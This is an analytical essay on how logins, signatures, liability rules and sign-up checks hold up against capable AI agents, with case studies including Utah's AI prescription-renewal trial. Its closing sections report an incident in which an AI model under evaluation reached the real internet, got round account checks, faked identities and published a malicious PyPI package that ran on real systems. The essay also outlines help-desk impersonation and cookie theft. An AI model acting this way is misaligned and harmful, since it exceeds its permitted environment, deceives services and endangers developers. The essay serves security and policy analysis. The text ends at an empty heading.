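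Suppose a company protects its accounts with keys that nobody could guess in the lifetime of the universe, but its help desk resets the login for one in 50 impostors who call. An attacker then has a 2% chance of getting into an account, almost entirely through the help desk. An attacker who calls the help desk about each of 50 employees' accounts has a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

Verizon reports that attackers impersonate both help-desk staff and employees who need a password reset. In one common scheme, an employee's inbox fills with junk mail, and then someone posing as IT support offers to fix the problem if the employee shares their screen. The login check doesn't stop the attacker, who works through a computer where the employee is already logged in. Fluent, patient conversation makes such schemes more effective, so this route depends on capability for the same reason phishing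 does.

Sending codes by text message makes security depend partly on the phone company. If its staff move a customer's number to a stranger's SIM card, the stranger receives the codes. Even a bank with excellent procedures may therefore depend on how carefully a phone shop assistant checks identity documents.

An attacker with a stolen session cookie can bypass the login without deceiving anybody. After a customer logs in, the site gives the browser a random string, the cookie, which the browser sends back with every request so that the customer needn't log in again for each page. Anyone with a copy can act as the customer until the session ends. *User Profiles* (2025) shows that an attacker who can alter the files on a victim's computer can obtain the cookies despite the browser's encryption and take over the session. A stolen cookie works even if the customer logged in with a hardware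 token, because a second login factor protects only the login event, as the security vendor SpyCloud puts it in *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

Criminals use programs called infostealers to collect cookies and saved passwords, which they then sell. Verizon examined offers from brokers who sell access to company networks. Access through an ordinary account typically cost about $700, and through an administrator's account about $1,300. The buyer needs money rather than skill, so a better model changes little here, except perhaps by making infostealers easier to write.

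It is harder to say how many attacks result from such leaks. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak within the year, and for half of those, a leak came in the 95 days before the attack became public. The timing alone is weak evidence that leaks led to the attacks, because small organisations in the data typically had seven leaks a year. If seven leaks occurred at random times, at least one would fall in any given 95-day period 88% of the time.

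### Lending a secret on purpose

A customer who wants an agent to pay bills or book travel may give it a password or let it use a browser that is already logged in. The cryptography still works, but the gatekeeper can no longer assume that whoever holds the secret is the customer.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of what AI agents have the power to do, lists actions that an agent might take in a logged-in browser, including reading protected pages, downloading files that only the account holder may see, uploading files from the computer and submitting forms. The agent doesn't need to know the password for any of these, because the site receives the requests from the right browser with the right cookie. For the same reason, agents in Ousat and colleagues' tests got past Google's background scoring once they had an established account to use.

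How much can go wrong depends on what the owner lends. An agent with a password can use it from any computer and can often change it. An agent in a logged-in browser can usually do whatever the session allows, including things the owner never mentioned. Some services also offer OAuth tokens, which let a program use an account without its password. The owner can often limit a token to certain actions and cancel it without changing the password.

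Lending even limited access creates another secret that can be stolen. Verizon recounts how attackers obtained the tokens that customers had granted to Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce, and used them to copy those customers' data from Salesforce. The customers' data was exposed even though they had kept their own passwords safe, because the company they had lent access to had not protected the tokens.

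Employers may not know how much their staff are lending. Verizon found that more than 15% of users in the average company had installed AI browser extensions without authorisation, and that these extensions often collect what the user is viewing.

As agents become more capable, people have more reason to lend them secrets. There is little point in giving a bank login to an agent that can't find the payment page. Once an agent can do the job reliably, the login barrier stops it only until the account owner chooses to share the login. The owner would face the same risks in hiring a person to do the task, but an agent is cheaper and available at any hour.

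### Comparing the login methods

The methods differ most in whether an imitation site can make use of the holder.

| Method | Can someone copy the secret? | Can someone trick the holder into using it for them? | Can recovery bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, and the copy works until the password changes | Yes | Yes, often through an e-mailed link |
| Text-message code | Yes, for a few minutes, or by taking over the phone number | Yes | Yes, and the code is often itself the recovery method |
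| Authenticator app | Yes, if someone copies the stored secret that generates the codes | Yes, by getting them to read out or type in a code | Yes |
| Passkey | Sometimes, since many password managers copy the key between devices | Not through an imitation site, but possibly through the genuine one | Yes, including through the account that stores the passkey |
| Hardware token | Rarely, and usually only with the token in hand and costly equipment | Not through an imitation site, but possibly through the genuine one | Yes, unless the only fallback is another token |

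Besides generating codes, authenticator apps often support push approval, in which the customer taps a button on their phone to confirm that they are logging in. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) examines both methods for freshness, which prevents anyone from reusing an old code or approval, and session binding, which ties each code or approval to one login. Without session binding, a customer who taps the button may be letting someone else in. Passkeys and tokens have both properties because they sign a new challenge together with the site's address.

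The last column hardly varies. A gatekeeper that moves from passwords to tokens but still resets accounts by phone blocks attacks through imitation sites but remains just as open to attacks by phone. Many haven't even moved to tokens. In one set of cloud accounts that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator who could log in without a second factor.

### What a token can't prove

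A signature from a hardware token proves possession by showing that the right device took part in this login at this site. If the token requires a touch, the signature also shows that somebody touched it, and if it requires a fingerprint or PIN, that person was probably the owner. The signature doesn't show what the owner thought they were approving.

Suppose a customer wants to pay a $50 electricity bill from an infected computer. The malware submits a $5,000 transfer instead, and the bank asks for a signature. The customer's token blinks just as it would for the electricity bill, so the customer touches it, and the bank receives a valid signature for a payment the customer never meant to make.

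Attackers can also get in without infecting the computer. Some services let people connect a television or other device by entering a short code on the service's website. In device-code phishing, which SpyCloud lists among the ways attackers got past authentication in 2025, the code comes from the attacker's device. Checking the address doesn't protect the customer, who enters the code on the genuine website and uses a genuine token. The service then logs the attacker in.

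An agent that works all day with its owner's token nearby raises the same problem without any attacker. If it asks for a touch thirty times, the owner will probably stop reading the requests. A token with its own screen can do better by displaying the amount and payee and signing exactly what it displays. The bank then has evidence that the device showed the details, but not that the owner read them, understood them or was free to refuse.

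### How far secrets depend on skill

The protection that a random code gives doesn't depend on a machine's capability. But in practice a secret-based barrier also includes the people who hold secrets, the staff who reset them and the computers that store them. Machines can get better at persuading these people, so that part of the barrier is a capability-gap barrier.

How much a secret-based barrier relies on people recognising impostors depends on the gatekeeper's choices. A system with passwords and a telephone help desk relies on it almost entirely, so better language and speech models weaken the barrier directly. The reliance is much smaller if the gatekeeper uses hardware tokens, allows only a second token as a fallback and keeps sessions short, although device-code phishing and careless lending remain risks.

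The breach figures don't yet show that capability has made much difference. Measured by the old method, the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 16%, and live deception kept roughly the same share as the year before. This evidence is limited, because a share can fall while the number of thefts rises, and the data stop in October 2025, several generations of models ago. The experiments show that deception tailored to each person has become cheap enough to use on thousands of people at once. The next few years of breach reports should show whether criminals have adopted it on that scale.

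## Requirements that a person answer for the act

A hardware token can show that the right device approved a payment, but it can't compensate anyone for a mistaken payment. For acts that can do serious harm, gatekeepers often add an accountability-based barrier so that somebody will answer for the result. A pharmacist needs a licensed prescriber's name before dispensing a prescription medicine. American federal courts require every brief to be signed by a lawyer, or by the litigant if there is no lawyer.

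Courts and pharmacies don't require the person who signs a document to have prepared it. Junior lawyers have long drafted briefs for partners to sign, and a nurse may prepare a repeat prescription for a doctor to sign. If the brief misleads the court, the partner answers for it. Software can therefore do all of the drafting, but a person must still sign the document and answer for it.

### What software can't put at stake

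When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions in January 2026, the head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine was about "judgment, context, and accountability". A skilled enough system could supply judgment and context, but its skill would not make it accountable.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) explains the problem through American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human broker or lawyer who cheats a client may lose money, reputation, future work or liberty, so the law can use self-interest to keep them loyal. An AI agent has none of these to lose. Its developers could train it to avoid breaking rules, but then the threat of punishment would be influencing the developers rather than the agent.

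Giving a program money does little to change who answers for its acts. The deposit proposed for curl's bug reports would work even if a program paid it, but the money would legally belong to a person or company, and the risk of losing it would deter that owner. A company can also answer for the act, since it can own assets, hold licences and appear in court.

Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on agents that make huge numbers of uninterpretable decisions very quickly. The people behind an agent still respond to the threat of a lawsuit if a court can connect them to the harm. Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts can often do this. One company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product, and an outsider can't tell whose decision caused the failure without internal records. A signature avoids this problem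 by establishing in advance who will answer for the act.

### Signers with little to lose

The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to someone who can't pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Someone who owns $5,000 can lose only $5,000, even if their act may cause $50,000 of harm, so they will take about as much care as if the harm were $5,000.

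Anonymity and distance have a similar effect. Let H be the harm, A the assets of the person responsible and f the chance that a victim finds them and wins. The liability they actually expect, if the harm occurs, is

L = f × min(H, A).

A wealthy signer also expects to lose $5,000 if victims find the signer only one time in ten, or if the signer lives in a country that enforces only a tenth of judgments. Identity checks make a signer traceable, which raises f, the chance that victims find the signer.

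This creates a problem for any gatekeeper that accepts anyone's signature, because the people who could pay a victim least are the cheapest to hire. Suppose a program's operator needs a signature on work that has a 2% chance of causing the $50,000 loss. A signer who can cover the loss and doesn't check the work expects to lose $1,000, and will want at least that much to sign. The signer with $5,000 expects to lose only $100.

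Gatekeepers can exclude such signers by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets, so that there is money to pay a claim. They can also accept only licensed professionals, who could lose their careers as well as their savings. Prison deters even people who own nothing, which is one reason a false mortgage application can bring both a civil claim and a criminal penalty.

### When a signer reads the work

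Even a solvent, traceable signer doesn't necessarily read what they sign. Suppose software prepares a document that has a chance q0 of containing a costly error, and careful review lowers that chance to q1. If the signer doesn't review the document, the expected liability is q0 × L. If the signer does, it is q1 × L plus the cost of the review, r. A signer who cares only about money therefore reads the document only if

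(q0 − q1) × L > r.

Suppose a signer is liable for $50,000 if there is an error, and review takes $100 worth of the signer's time. If review cuts the chance of error from 2% to 0.5%, it is worth $750, so the signer reads. Now suppose better software errs only 0.2% of the time and review cuts that to 0.05%. Review still catches three errors in four, but it is worth only $75, so the signer stops reading, even though the law hasn't changed and the signature looks the same.

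| Situation | Chance of error, without and with review | Liability | Value of review | Cost of review | Does the signer read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early software | 2%, 0.5% | $50,000 | $750 | $100 | Yes |
| Better software | 0.2%, 0.05% | $50,000 | $75 | $100 | No |
| Early software, signer with $5,000 | 2%, 0.5% | $5,000 | $75 | $100 | No |
| Better software, quicker review | 0.2%, 0.05% | $50,000 | $75 | $20 | Yes |

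With these figures, reading the documents costs more than it saves once the software makes fewer than about one costly error in 375 documents. People who seldom find a mistake may also become worse at noticing one. If they caught only a quarter of the errors, the threshold would rise to one error in 125 documents.

Signing a document without reading it doesn't always leave people worse off. In the example, 0.5% of documents contained a costly error when the signer read the early software's work, and only 0.2% do when nobody reads the better software's work. If L equals the full harm, skipping the review is also the right decision for society, since it saves $100 of work and adds only $75 of harm. But if the true harm is $200,000 and the signer is liable for a quarter of it, review would prevent $300 of harm and the signer still won't do it.

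Better software also makes signatures cheaper. With the early software, the signer's lowest expected cost was $350, with $100 for the review and $250 for the errors it missed. With the better software, it is $100, the expected cost of signing without a review. A program still needs a person to get past the barrier, but that person should be willing to sign for less than a third of the old price.

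A gatekeeper that wants signers to keep reading can raise the liability, L, but it would have to keep raising it as the software improved. L must exceed about $67,000 at an error rate of 0.2% and $667,000 at 0.02%, which many signers couldn't pay. The gatekeeper can instead punish signers for not reading, whether or not harm follows. If an auditor checks one signature in a hundred and fines the signer $5,000 when the document wasn't read, reading saves an expected $50 in fines on top of the $75, and the signer reads again. Professional discipline can also punish not reading, because a licensing board can act against a careless doctor before a patient is hurt.

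### Signatures that nobody stood behind

Before language models existed, people often signed documents without reading them. After the American housing market collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders in many states needed sworn statements to repossess homes. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. In a month of 160 working hours, that allows just under a minute for each. In the statements, he said he personally knew the facts of the loan, but he hadn't checked most of those facts.

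At another firm, DocX, employees signed in one another's names, and its founder, Lorraine Brown, went to prison for a scheme involving more than a million documents. In 2012 the five largest companies that handled mortgage payments reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses. Until then, most of the homeowners had not contested their cases, so there was little chance that anyone would test a particular signature, and f in the notation above was tiny.

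ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the health insurer Cigna flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Because they worked in batches, they didn't necessarily look at each file. Cigna disputed the report, describing the system as a way to pay routine claims faster, and pointed out that patients had already received the treatment.

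According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. A doctor who wrongly refused a claim therefore risked very little, and the patient got the bill. The Cigna and foreclosure cases show that a legal duty to sign leads to little reading when few people challenge the result. They don't show that better AI leads people to stop reading, because neither Cigna's software nor the foreclosure paperwork was sophisticated.

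Requiring a person to sign a court filing doesn't ensure that they check it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and got back several cases that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

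Signers decide whether to check a filing based on the error rate they think the software has. Schwartz told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent a case, and LoDuca trusted Schwartz. LoDuca therefore didn't read the cases, although the inequality seems to predict that he would, since looking up a citation takes minutes and the software's actual error rate was high. Fluent software can lead people to stop checking its output long before it is accurate enough to justify their confidence.

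Later penalties were heavier. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. Two months earlier, a federal judge in Alabama had disqualified three lawyers from a case instead of fining them, having decided that fines and embarrassment weren't a deterrent. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 such incidents worldwide in his database. Many involved people who were representing themselves, so the threat of losing a law licence could not deter them.

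That total doesn't show that sanctions fail, because the number of people using AI to write briefs was growing quickly, and nobody has counted the briefs that lawyers checked for fear of a fine. The barrier did work as designed in one respect, since judges didn't need to find out how ChatGPT had produced the citations when a named person had signed for them.

### Radiologists and the software that reads scans

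In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. They did so even though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better than they could within five years.

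Two radiologists normally read each breast-screening scan in Sweden. In a trial there, software largely replaced the second reader, but a radiologist still took responsibility for every result. The software scored the scans of about 40,000 women for risk, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. Doctors did 44% fewer readings than in a comparison group of the same size, and found 244 cancers compared with 203.

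Liability is only one possible reason for this. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, demand for scans has grown, and software that does well in one hospital may do worse in another. But Mousa did find a direct link to liability in insurance, since some malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed and signed. A doctor with such a policy who leaves a scan unread bears the whole loss personally.

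Regulators can also drop the requirement that a doctor interpret medical images. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. In 2018 the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Its maker took out malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for the program's results, so patients could sue the company instead of a doctor.

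### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has been testing whether a similar change can work for prescriptions. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but in 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can waive particular rules for a company while the state studies the results. Its first agreement on prescription renewals was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers medical questions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. In that announcement, the law's sponsor, Senator Kirk Cullimore, described the principle as "doctor, not device".

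A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of a current medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The software checks a national database of prescriptions, then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only the medicines on a list of about 190, and it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

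The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It reduces the doctors' role in three steps.

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
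3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Under the contract, the state gives up its power to act against Doctronic for prescribing without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The state also gives up its power to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and relies on the software without dealing with the patient. But every patient keeps the right to sue, and Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Doctronic must also protect the two state agencies from any claims that result from its work.

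Doctronic's terms of service initially limited the company's liability. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) criticised a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced the $200 cap, a review that cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5% would have been worth $3 to the company. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

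Doctronic's *Terms of Service* have since changed. Each Utah renewal now counts as the practice of medicine by the named doctor, "whether or not that physician reviews" it. The special liability limit for the company's general AI tool doesn't apply to these renewals. Patients agree to take most disputes to private arbitration, though they may opt out.

| Consequence of a harmful renewal | Doctronic | The named doctor |
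|---|---|---|
| Claim for compensation | Possible, since the contract preserves all remedies | Possible, since the terms make the renewal the doctor's act |
| State enforcement or professional discipline | Waived while the company keeps to the agreement | Waived if the doctor only lends a name |
| Losing the right to operate | The state can end the trial at any time | None from the trial itself |

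It isn't clear who would pay for any harm. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible, but courts haven't yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to, according to Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Private arbitration could delay a ruling further by keeping disputes out of court. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. The contract requires the company to have adequate financial resources but doesn't require insurance or set a minimum sum. If a young company fails, patients are therefore still partly exposed to Shavell's problem, that those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it.

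### What happened after the launch

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the agreement only after the service had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

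The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answers the board's objection to the first step but not to the later ones. The American College of Physicians made that point in a letter objecting to any renewal without "contemporaneous physician review and accountability".

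In its May memorandum, the Office questions how much review the old system provides. It says a doctor covering for a colleague often approves renewals from a queue, with little attention to recent tests or changes in the patient's health. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. If doctors barely review the renewals they sign, software that asks every patient about side effects may be an improvement. But the Office also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what most renewals treat.

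The early results are encouraging but can't settle the argument. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one doctor approved 97% of all the renewal recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean about 720 recommendations, including about 22 that neither doctor approved. The software would send the other 280 requests to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of those referrals too cautious.

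These doctors work for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analysis rated the risk from the disagreements "minor-to-moderate" or lower. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

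Agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence about rare, expensive errors, though, and those errors determine whether review is worthwhile. Suppose a doctor's review of a renewal costs $10 and a serious error costs $50,000. Review then pays if it prevents more than one serious error in 5,000 renewals. At 95% confidence, 250 cases without a serious error would rule out only rates above about one in 83, and 1,250 such cases would rule out only rates above about one in 400. To rule out a rate of one in 5,000, the state would need about 15,000 cases without a serious error, roughly twelve times as many patients as the first two steps cover.

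Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from July. The trial was still in its first phase in August. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a sample of 10% of cases in the second phase, while the contract calls for checking all of them. The contract lets the Office's director approve such a change in writing.

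The state tightened some of the rules. Its slides for the medical board mention clearer terms on liability, better access to patients' records and the removal of one drug from the list. The May memorandum had proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring extra questions and regular doctor's visits for people who take blood thinners. The Office also set up a joint working group with the board.

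Meanwhile the programme grew to include a second company, Legion, which received permission to renew some psychiatric medicines on similar terms. The Utah Department of Commerce says this agreement also waives licensing enforcement but no liability or legal remedy. By October there were four such trials, and Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. According to the state's slides, there were about 40 further proposals.

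Utah is also considering what should replace a temporary waiver. One option in the slides resembles a doctor's career, with federal evaluation in place of medical school, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing discipline by the state. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Losing a licence would cost the company that sells the software a great deal of money. A state licence wouldn't settle whether such software needs approval from the FDA. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought that approval.

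### Responsibility without control

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, envisions each doctor managing thousands more patients than today. A doctor responsible for 5,000 of Utah's renewals a month would need 167 hours to read them at two minutes each, which is about a month of full-time work. Once the contract no longer requires a doctor to read each renewal, most will probably go out unread under that doctor's name.

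Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Public accounts concentrated more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them out of practice.

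Some people who answer for a machine's mistake could have prevented it. LoDuca could have looked up the invented cases in a few minutes, so fining him gave other lawyers a reason to check. But a doctor whose name goes on 5,000 renewals can't do much about any one of them. The error rate depends on Doctronic, which can adjust how readily its software approves requests. Oskowitz has said the company may do this after so many referrals proved too cautious. Making the doctor pay for an error therefore shifts the loss without making the next error less likely.

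There are still good reasons to keep a named doctor. A harmed patient knows whom to ask and doesn't have to work out which of several companies caused the problem. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can also reveal that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who is answerable for that patient has a reason to look. Even a doctor who never reads the renewals has some influence, because they can refuse to lend their name or charge more for it. If the software errs in 0.2% of renewals and each error costs the doctor $50,000, the doctor should charge at least $100 per renewal. Doctronic would then have a reason to reduce the errors.

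That last argument depends on the doctor knowing the error rate and being free to quit. It is weaker if only the company has the data, or if the doctor assumes that the state's waiver of discipline also protects against patients' lawsuits. The waiver also removes one of the few reasons for a doctor to keep reading after the software becomes good, because the state could otherwise discipline a doctor for signing without reading, even if no one had yet been hurt.

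During the first phase, when a doctor reads every renewal, making that doctor responsible encourages careful reading. Once doctors see only a sample, it is better to hold the company responsible, because it controls the software and sees all the results. Cheong and colleagues similarly argue that liability for AI agents in general should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, as some laws on automated driving already provide. They suggest strict liability for certain harms, so that victims needn't prove carelessness, and rules that require a company to disprove fault when it holds the evidence.

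Holding the company liable for errors would help patients only if the company could pay. A state could require insurance for each prescription renewal and let the insurer set the price. An insurer that had to pay for every serious error would want to know how often the software made one, and could demand that doctors review the riskier renewals.

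## Barriers that combine the kinds, and barriers that fit none

Utah's prescription renewals require both an identity check and somebody to be accountable for the result. Most barriers around valuable things are similar sequences of steps, and software may pass some steps easily and fail others.

### Opening a bank account

Suppose an American bank lets people open accounts through an app. The applicant fills in a form with their name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, then photographs their passport. The app records a few seconds of video while the applicant turns their head, and compares the face with the passport photo. The bank texts a code to the applicant's phone. Finally, the applicant certifies under penalty of perjury that the Social Security number is correct.

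An agent working for a real applicant fills in the form, and the applicant supplies everything else in two or three minutes. The checks matter more when somebody runs a program to open accounts for people who don't exist. The table applies the test of unlimited skill to that case.

| Check | What a perfectly skilled program still lacks | Kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Nothing, unless the bank compares the details with official records | Capability-gap |
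| Photo of a passport | Nothing | Capability-gap |
| Live video of a face | Nothing | Capability-gap |
| Code sent to a phone | A phone number | Secret-based, plus the price of a number |
| Declaration | A person to hold liable | Accountability-based |

A bank that receives only pictures of a customer's passport and face as proof of identity can judge only whether the pictures look right, and a skilled enough program could produce pictures that do. Faces aren't secret either, since most people's are in photographs online.

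The bank could make the passport check much stronger by turning it into a secret-based barrier, and the customer would still only have to hold up a passport. Many passports contain a chip that stores the holder's details and photo, signed with the issuing government's private key. If the app reads the chip and checks the signature, skill with images won't help a forger. Many chips also hold their own private key, so copying the data from a real passport isn't enough.

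The declaration depends on the earlier checks, because the threat of punishment works only if the bank knows whom to report. If the passport and the face are both fake, the declaration doesn't bind anyone. The app's accountability-based barrier therefore depends on two capability gaps, and better image software can defeat it even if the law stays the same.

### Adding costs and choosing routes

When an actor must pass every check, the costs add up. Suppose an actor applies under an invented identity, and the form costs $1 to complete, a forged passport photo $15, a forged video $30 and a phone number $4. The declaration costs nothing because no real person is making it. Passing the whole barrier then costs $50.

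Now suppose better software cuts the first three costs to $3 in total. Getting past the barrier then costs $7, mostly for the phone number. If the bank starts reading passport chips, this method stops working, because a forged photo will not pass at any price.

Somebody could also pay a real person $100 to open an account and hand it over. That person can pass every check in the table, because they have a passport, a face and a phone, and can make a declaration that binds them. One payment therefore replaces the separate costs of defeating each check. The price mostly reflects the risk of being caught, and, as with other hired signers, people with little to lose will charge the least.

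When a barrier can be passed by several routes, an attacker takes the cheapest. Getting past the bank's barrier originally cost $50, because the alternative, hiring someone with a genuine passport, cost $100. Better software cut the cost to $7, and reading the passports' chips then raised it to $100. Making the chip check stricter would not raise it further, because the remaining attackers are hiring people with genuine passports. Recovering an account by telephone is another such route, and it can be cheaper than getting past a strong login.

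Single steps can have alternatives too. If c(i, j) is the cost of getting past step i by method j, the cheapest way through the whole sequence costs

C = Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j).

An attacker picks the cheapest method for each step and adds up the costs. This assumes that a method used for one step doesn't help with another, but a hired person can help with several.

Adding checks also turns away some real applicants. Suppose there are five checks and failures are independent. A program that passes each check 90% of the time will pass all five 59% of the time. If real applicants pass each check 98% of the time, nearly one in ten will fail at least one. A bank could turn away fewer of them by allowing retries or offering another route, but either would also help the program.

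### An AI model registers an account

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, a model to which it restricts access, on a hacking exercise that involved breaking into a made-up company's system and retrieving hidden data. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the real internet. The model decided to publish a malicious package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and needed an account to do so.

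In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model needed an e-mail address for a PyPI account, and a phone number to create the e-mail address. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to buy one, all of which failed.

The phone number was the only requirement that the model never met. It went back a step and found a free e-mail provider that didn't require one and that PyPI hadn't blocked. In the formula above, the e-mail step had two methods, and the model switched to the one whose requirements it could meet.

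The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model entered one company's database using credentials that company had leaked.

The sign-up was slow. Anthropic's later assessment numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The model had chosen its plan by action 69 and published the package shortly after action 1,395, about 70% of the run later. It spent about a quarter of the run trying e-mail providers and looking for a phone number or money. The runs Anthropic investigated lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, the model took at least seven hours to do what would take a person with a phone and an e-mail address a few minutes, plus the time to write the package.

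CAPTCHAs caused much of the delay. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the one in PyPI's sign-up stumped the model. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a puzzle in which the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images for so long that the puzzle expired. The data scientist Colin Fraser, who read the transcript, estimated that about 95% of it was spent on CAPTCHAs. That rough guess is probably too high, since about a quarter of the model's actions came after it had published the package, though the share of actions may differ from the share of words. Fraser also noticed that the model spent half an hour on puzzles after it had already created an e-mail address.

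The CAPTCHAs only delayed Mythos 5, and other models may solve them faster. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) contrasts the episode with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHAs.

### What the sign-up never required

PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) lists several other defences: CAPTCHAs, verified e-mail addresses, request rate limits and a block on known throwaway e-mail domains. Since 2023, new users have also had to turn on two-factor login before they can manage a project, according to PyPI (2023).

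Two-factor login protects an existing account from intruders, but it does little to screen newcomers, because they set up the second factor themselves. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a spam campaign that year that created 207 accounts in four hours and later published more than 1,500 empty projects. The campaign's first account had two-factor login enabled from the day it was created.

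None of these defences required a person to answer for what the account published. PyPI accepts any valid e-mail address, which, it says, "delegates some of the responsibility of account security to the email provider". Some e-mail providers rely on phone companies, whose customers at least have to pay. A newcomer who uses a provider without this check avoids the only part of the chain that might identify them.

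Requiring a legally responsible person might have stopped Mythos 5. When Anthropic paused a copy of the transcript and questioned the model about its plans, it said it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. Nobody tested this in the original run, and the model's answers to such questions often contradicted one another. In Anthropic's later simulations of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, a category that included faking an identity, in 82% of runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model got past GitHub's sign-up checks and created fake accounts during separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July.

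According to Fiedler, PyPI now checks the reputation of e-mail addresses and rejects those it identifies as disposable. The check also let PyPI lift its block on new Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which had kept out honest users along with spammers. It raises the price of passing the e-mail step, but only to that of the cheapest address it still accepts. An attacker could also try to take over somebody else's account. PyPI (2025) describes how people bought expired internet domains to receive the former owners' password-reset messages. PyPI now checks for expired domains.

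### Price and proof of work

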